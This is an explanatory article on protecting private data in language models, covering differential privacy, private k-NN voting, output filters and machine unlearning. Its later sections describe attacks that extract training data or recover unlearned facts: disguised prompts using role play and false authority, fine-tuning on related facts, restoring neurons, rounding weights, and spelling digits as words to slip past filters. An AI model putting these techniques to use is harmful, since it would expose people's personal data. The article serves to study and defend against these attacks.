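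| Model | Extracted after ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 | Accuracy on MNLI, ordinary → DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 831 | 364 | 0 | 79% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,096 | 691 | 0 | 87% → 74% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 175 | 218 | 0 | 75% → 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 129 | 109 | 0 | 54% → 32% |

Clipping considerably reduced leakage in two of the models, but Gemma 3 leaked more with it than without it. With clipping, Llama leaked every detail that appeared 50 times. With both clipping and noise, no model leaked anything, even when the attacker sampled ten answers for each detail.

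The last column shows that private fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After private fine-tuning, VaultGemma did no better than guessing, which gives about 33%. Noor and colleagues used batches of only 64 examples, which leaves the noise large compared with the total, so a developer with more data and bigger batches could probably lose less accuracy.

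#### The largest privately trained models

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, from the start with DP-SGD on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Google called it the largest open-weight language model trained this way, and Noor and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining in November 2026. Larger models have had only private fine-tuning. For example, Zhao and colleagues privately trained an adapter for a model with about 20 billion weights, which protects the fine-tuning records but not the pretraining data.

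Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data. Given 50 tokens from a passage, the model never reproduced the next 50, even when Google allowed for small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model showed some memorisation on this test. But VaultGemma answered only 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 and 6% for GPT-2. Google compares VaultGemma's overall ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

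Private models also make more factual errors. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics and used another model to check each claim. About 39% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 also scored 39%, although it dates from 2019 and could not have trained on Wikipedia's articles on these topics, which were created after 2020. VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles but gained no measurable advantage.

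Private fine-tuning had a similar effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on new Wikipedia articles about AI. Its share of correct claims rose from 33% to 38% with ordinary training, but was 32% with DP-SGD at ε = 8. These models tended to produce false statements when they had failed to learn a fact. Failing to learn a patient's allergy, for example, might be acceptable if the output made the gap clear.

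#### Facts that appear in many records

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a detail appears in k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). VaultGemma's guarantee counts each copy of a repeated passage as a separate record, so for a passage that appears seven times, the factor rises from 7.4 to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to be a useful limit.

For the same reason, the guarantee can't explain why Noor and colleagues extracted nothing that appeared 50 times. The noise turned out to be enough to stop the attacks they tried. Ramesh and colleagues got a similar result when they trained GPT-2 on invented facts. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even after 15 passes through data in which some facts appeared 60 times. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass.

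Larger models may be harder to protect. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that differential privacy protected names best in a model with 1 billion weights, but prevented memorisation less well in models with up to 8 billion.

A developer can extend the guarantee to cover all of a person's data by grouping that person's records and clipping their combined effect. This is feasible for a phone keyboard, where each person's messages come from one account. It's much harder for web pages or office emails, where someone else may have written the sensitive sentence.

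### Noisy voting in nearest-neighbour models

A k-NN model has no training steps to which a developer could add noise, so Private-kNN, one of the methods that Chadha and colleagues examined, adds noise when it produces an answer. It counts the nearest neighbours' votes for each label, adds random noise to each count, and returns the label with the highest noisy count.

Suppose the six-patient clinic uses k = 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. For a query at age 44, two neighbours vote "healthy" and the 45-year-old votes "ill", so the program returns "ill" 36% of the time. If the clinic had not stored the 45-year-old's record, all three neighbours would vote "healthy" and the program would return "ill" 14% of the time. A single answer therefore reveals little about whether the record is stored.

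If the attacker asks 100 times, though, the program will return "ill" about 36 times with the record and about 14 times without it, a difference that is easy to detect. The operator therefore has to track the privacy loss from every query. Chadha and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy, a version of differential privacy in which these losses add up. With this kind of noise, an operator who wants to answer four times as many queries within the same limit on total privacy loss has to double the noise.

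The noise matters less when many neighbours vote. If 200 out of 300 neighbours vote "healthy", the same noise will almost never change the answer. The method therefore suits large datasets in which neighbours mostly agree, but works badly for rare cases. The system also has to stop answering once the operator has used up the privacy limit. A model trained with DP-SGD can answer unlimited queries, because all of its privacy loss occurs during training.

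#### The 2024 audit

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on what a system leaks, and an audit shows how much an attacker can actually get. Chadha and colleagues audited Private-kNN and three related systems that train separate models on different parts of the data and have them vote on each answer. They built pairs of datasets that differed in one record, queried each system on both, and measured how well an attacker could tell which dataset the system was using.

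Leakage was highest when the attacker could choose a query and repeat it, and much lower when the queries were ordinary test data. It was also much higher in systems where a specially designed record could easily influence the votes. Li and colleagues' attackers likewise chose queries and added records to locate a patient in an exact k-NN system. Noise limits what such attackers learn, but an operator can add further protection by restricting people's ability to choose queries and add records.

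The audit also found that the usual calculations overstate the leakage. Some operators may therefore be adding more noise than they need or stopping too early, and neither measure protects the stored file.

### Filters on the output

A filter compares the model's output with the training data and blocks any long run of matching words. This stops exact copies with little computation and leaves the model unchanged, but it can miss a copy with one changed word in every sentence. Ippolito and others (2023), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that training text may still be recoverable when it can't be reproduced exactly.

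Cooper and colleagues measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted, and the share rose by about half when they allowed up to five changed tokens in each 50-token ending. A filter for exact 50-token matches would not block those additional passages.

The developer can lower the number of matching words that triggers the filter, but short matches are often harmless, as some of the ten-token matches in the Wikipedia tests were. A phone number is even shorter, and an attacker might get past a filter by asking for the digits as words. Visibly blocking an answer can also confirm to the attacker that the text was in the training data.

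### Deleting a record from a trained model

To remove a person's record from a k-NN model, the operator deletes its row. If a system combines the votes of several models, each trained on a separate share of the data, the operator has to retrain only the model whose share included the record.

The sure way to remove a record's influence from a single neural network is to retrain it from scratch without that record. A clinic can do this with a small classifier, but Google used 2,048 specialised chips to train even VaultGemma, and a popular service may receive new deletion requests every day. Private training reduces the need to retrain, because a model with a small ε is already close to what it would have been without any one person's record. It is only a partial solution when ε is large or the person appears in many records.

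#### How unlearning works

Machine unlearning tries to reach the same result as retraining by adjusting the finished model. The developer divides the data into a forget set and a retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step for the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting those records. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on the retain set, which amounts to minimising

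L_retain(w) − L_forget(w).

It is hard to know when to stop gradient ascent. In the clinic model, the record of the patient with the gene variant left a weight of −2, which would have been 0 without her. Gradient ascent on her record would raise the weight, but her loss would keep growing after the weight passed 0, so the loss doesn't show when to stop. If the weight reached 5 or 50, the model would be far too confident that anyone with the variant is healthy, and the extreme weight would be a sign that the clinic had deleted somebody's data.

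Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Its penalty for an answer in the forget set is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the probability the model now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability before unlearning and β is a setting. As p falls towards zero, so does the penalty, and the model has little more to gain from further changes. A simplified version is called SimNPO. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers, and RMU changes the embeddings of the forgotten text so that later layers can't use them properly.

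#### Recovering forgotten facts with better prompts

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested these four methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). Microsoft Research presented the findings to a wider audience in late November 2026 in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*.

They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on facts about 200 fictional authors, then had it unlearn two of them. A standard score called Forget Quality measures how closely the model's answers resemble those of a model that never learned about the two authors, with 1 as the best score. Another language model then tried to get the facts back. It disguised each of 40 questions in eight ways, such as role play, false claims of authority or an unfinished sentence, and revised its prompts when they failed. A third model judged how much of the right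 answer each reply revealed:

| Method | Forget Quality | Attacks judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The widely reported 84.3% figure is for RMU, which also had the worst Forget Quality. SimNPO's result is more worrying because a developer relying on the standard score would have judged its forgetting almost perfect.

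The exact percentages are less certain. An attack counted as a success if the judge's score was above 0.2 out of 1, and when a person checked ten replies, the judge was right about only seven. In two of the other three, the model had given a plausible but wrong answer. Some right answers may also be guesses. The paper's main example is a model's correct answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. Running the same attack on a model never trained on data about the two authors would show how much of the 70–80% is guesswork.

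When Gupta and colleagues translated the same questions into seven other languages without disguising them, fewer than 3% of replies shared enough words with the right answer to count as leaks. The result depends on the model and on how researchers score the replies. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found that forgetting varied substantially between languages and scripts in several families of multilingual models.

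#### Evidence from the weights

Other experiments test more directly whether the facts are still in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave an attacker some of the facts that a model had supposedly forgotten. The attacker fine-tuned the model on these facts, then asked it about other forgotten facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

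Separating the two groups of facts is important. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model, so a right answer may come from the test itself. In Deeb and Roger's design, the attacker never supplies the answers that the model recovers.

The same news report describes an Anthropic study from November 2026 of 23 models that had unlearned facts useful for hacking. Some scored close to 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, the same as guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still gave the right one the highest probability on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. In a few models, returning several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state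 made some right answers the most probable again. The unlearned facts were about computer security, not personal data, but developers use many of the same methods for both.

Compressing a model can undo unlearning. Developers often compress models by rounding their weights, and the forum post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes a 2024 experiment in which rounding to 4 bits recovered a substantial part of the forgotten knowledge. The likely reason is that unlearning changes most weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and the nearest available value is 0.5, both the old and new weights round to 0.5, which erases the change. A developer who tests the full model and then releases the compressed one could therefore release the deleted data.

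#### Working out a deleted fact from others

Facts that remain in a model may also reveal one that it has really lost. If unlearning removes the fact that Anna is Ben's mother but leaves the facts that Anna is Carl's mother and that Ben is Carl's full brother, a user can combine those two to recover the deleted fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes mapping such chains of related facts and unlearning the smallest set that breaks all of them. This makes the deletion more thorough, but it removes facts about Carl because Ben asked for privacy.

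In TRAILS's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*, Keivan Rezaei of the University of Maryland says that a new method can remove sensitive information from a model while preserving what it learned from everything else. A company would still struggle to prove to the person who asked for deletion that their data is gone, because no standard test reliably distinguishes a model that has lost a fact from one that has only stopped giving it, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).
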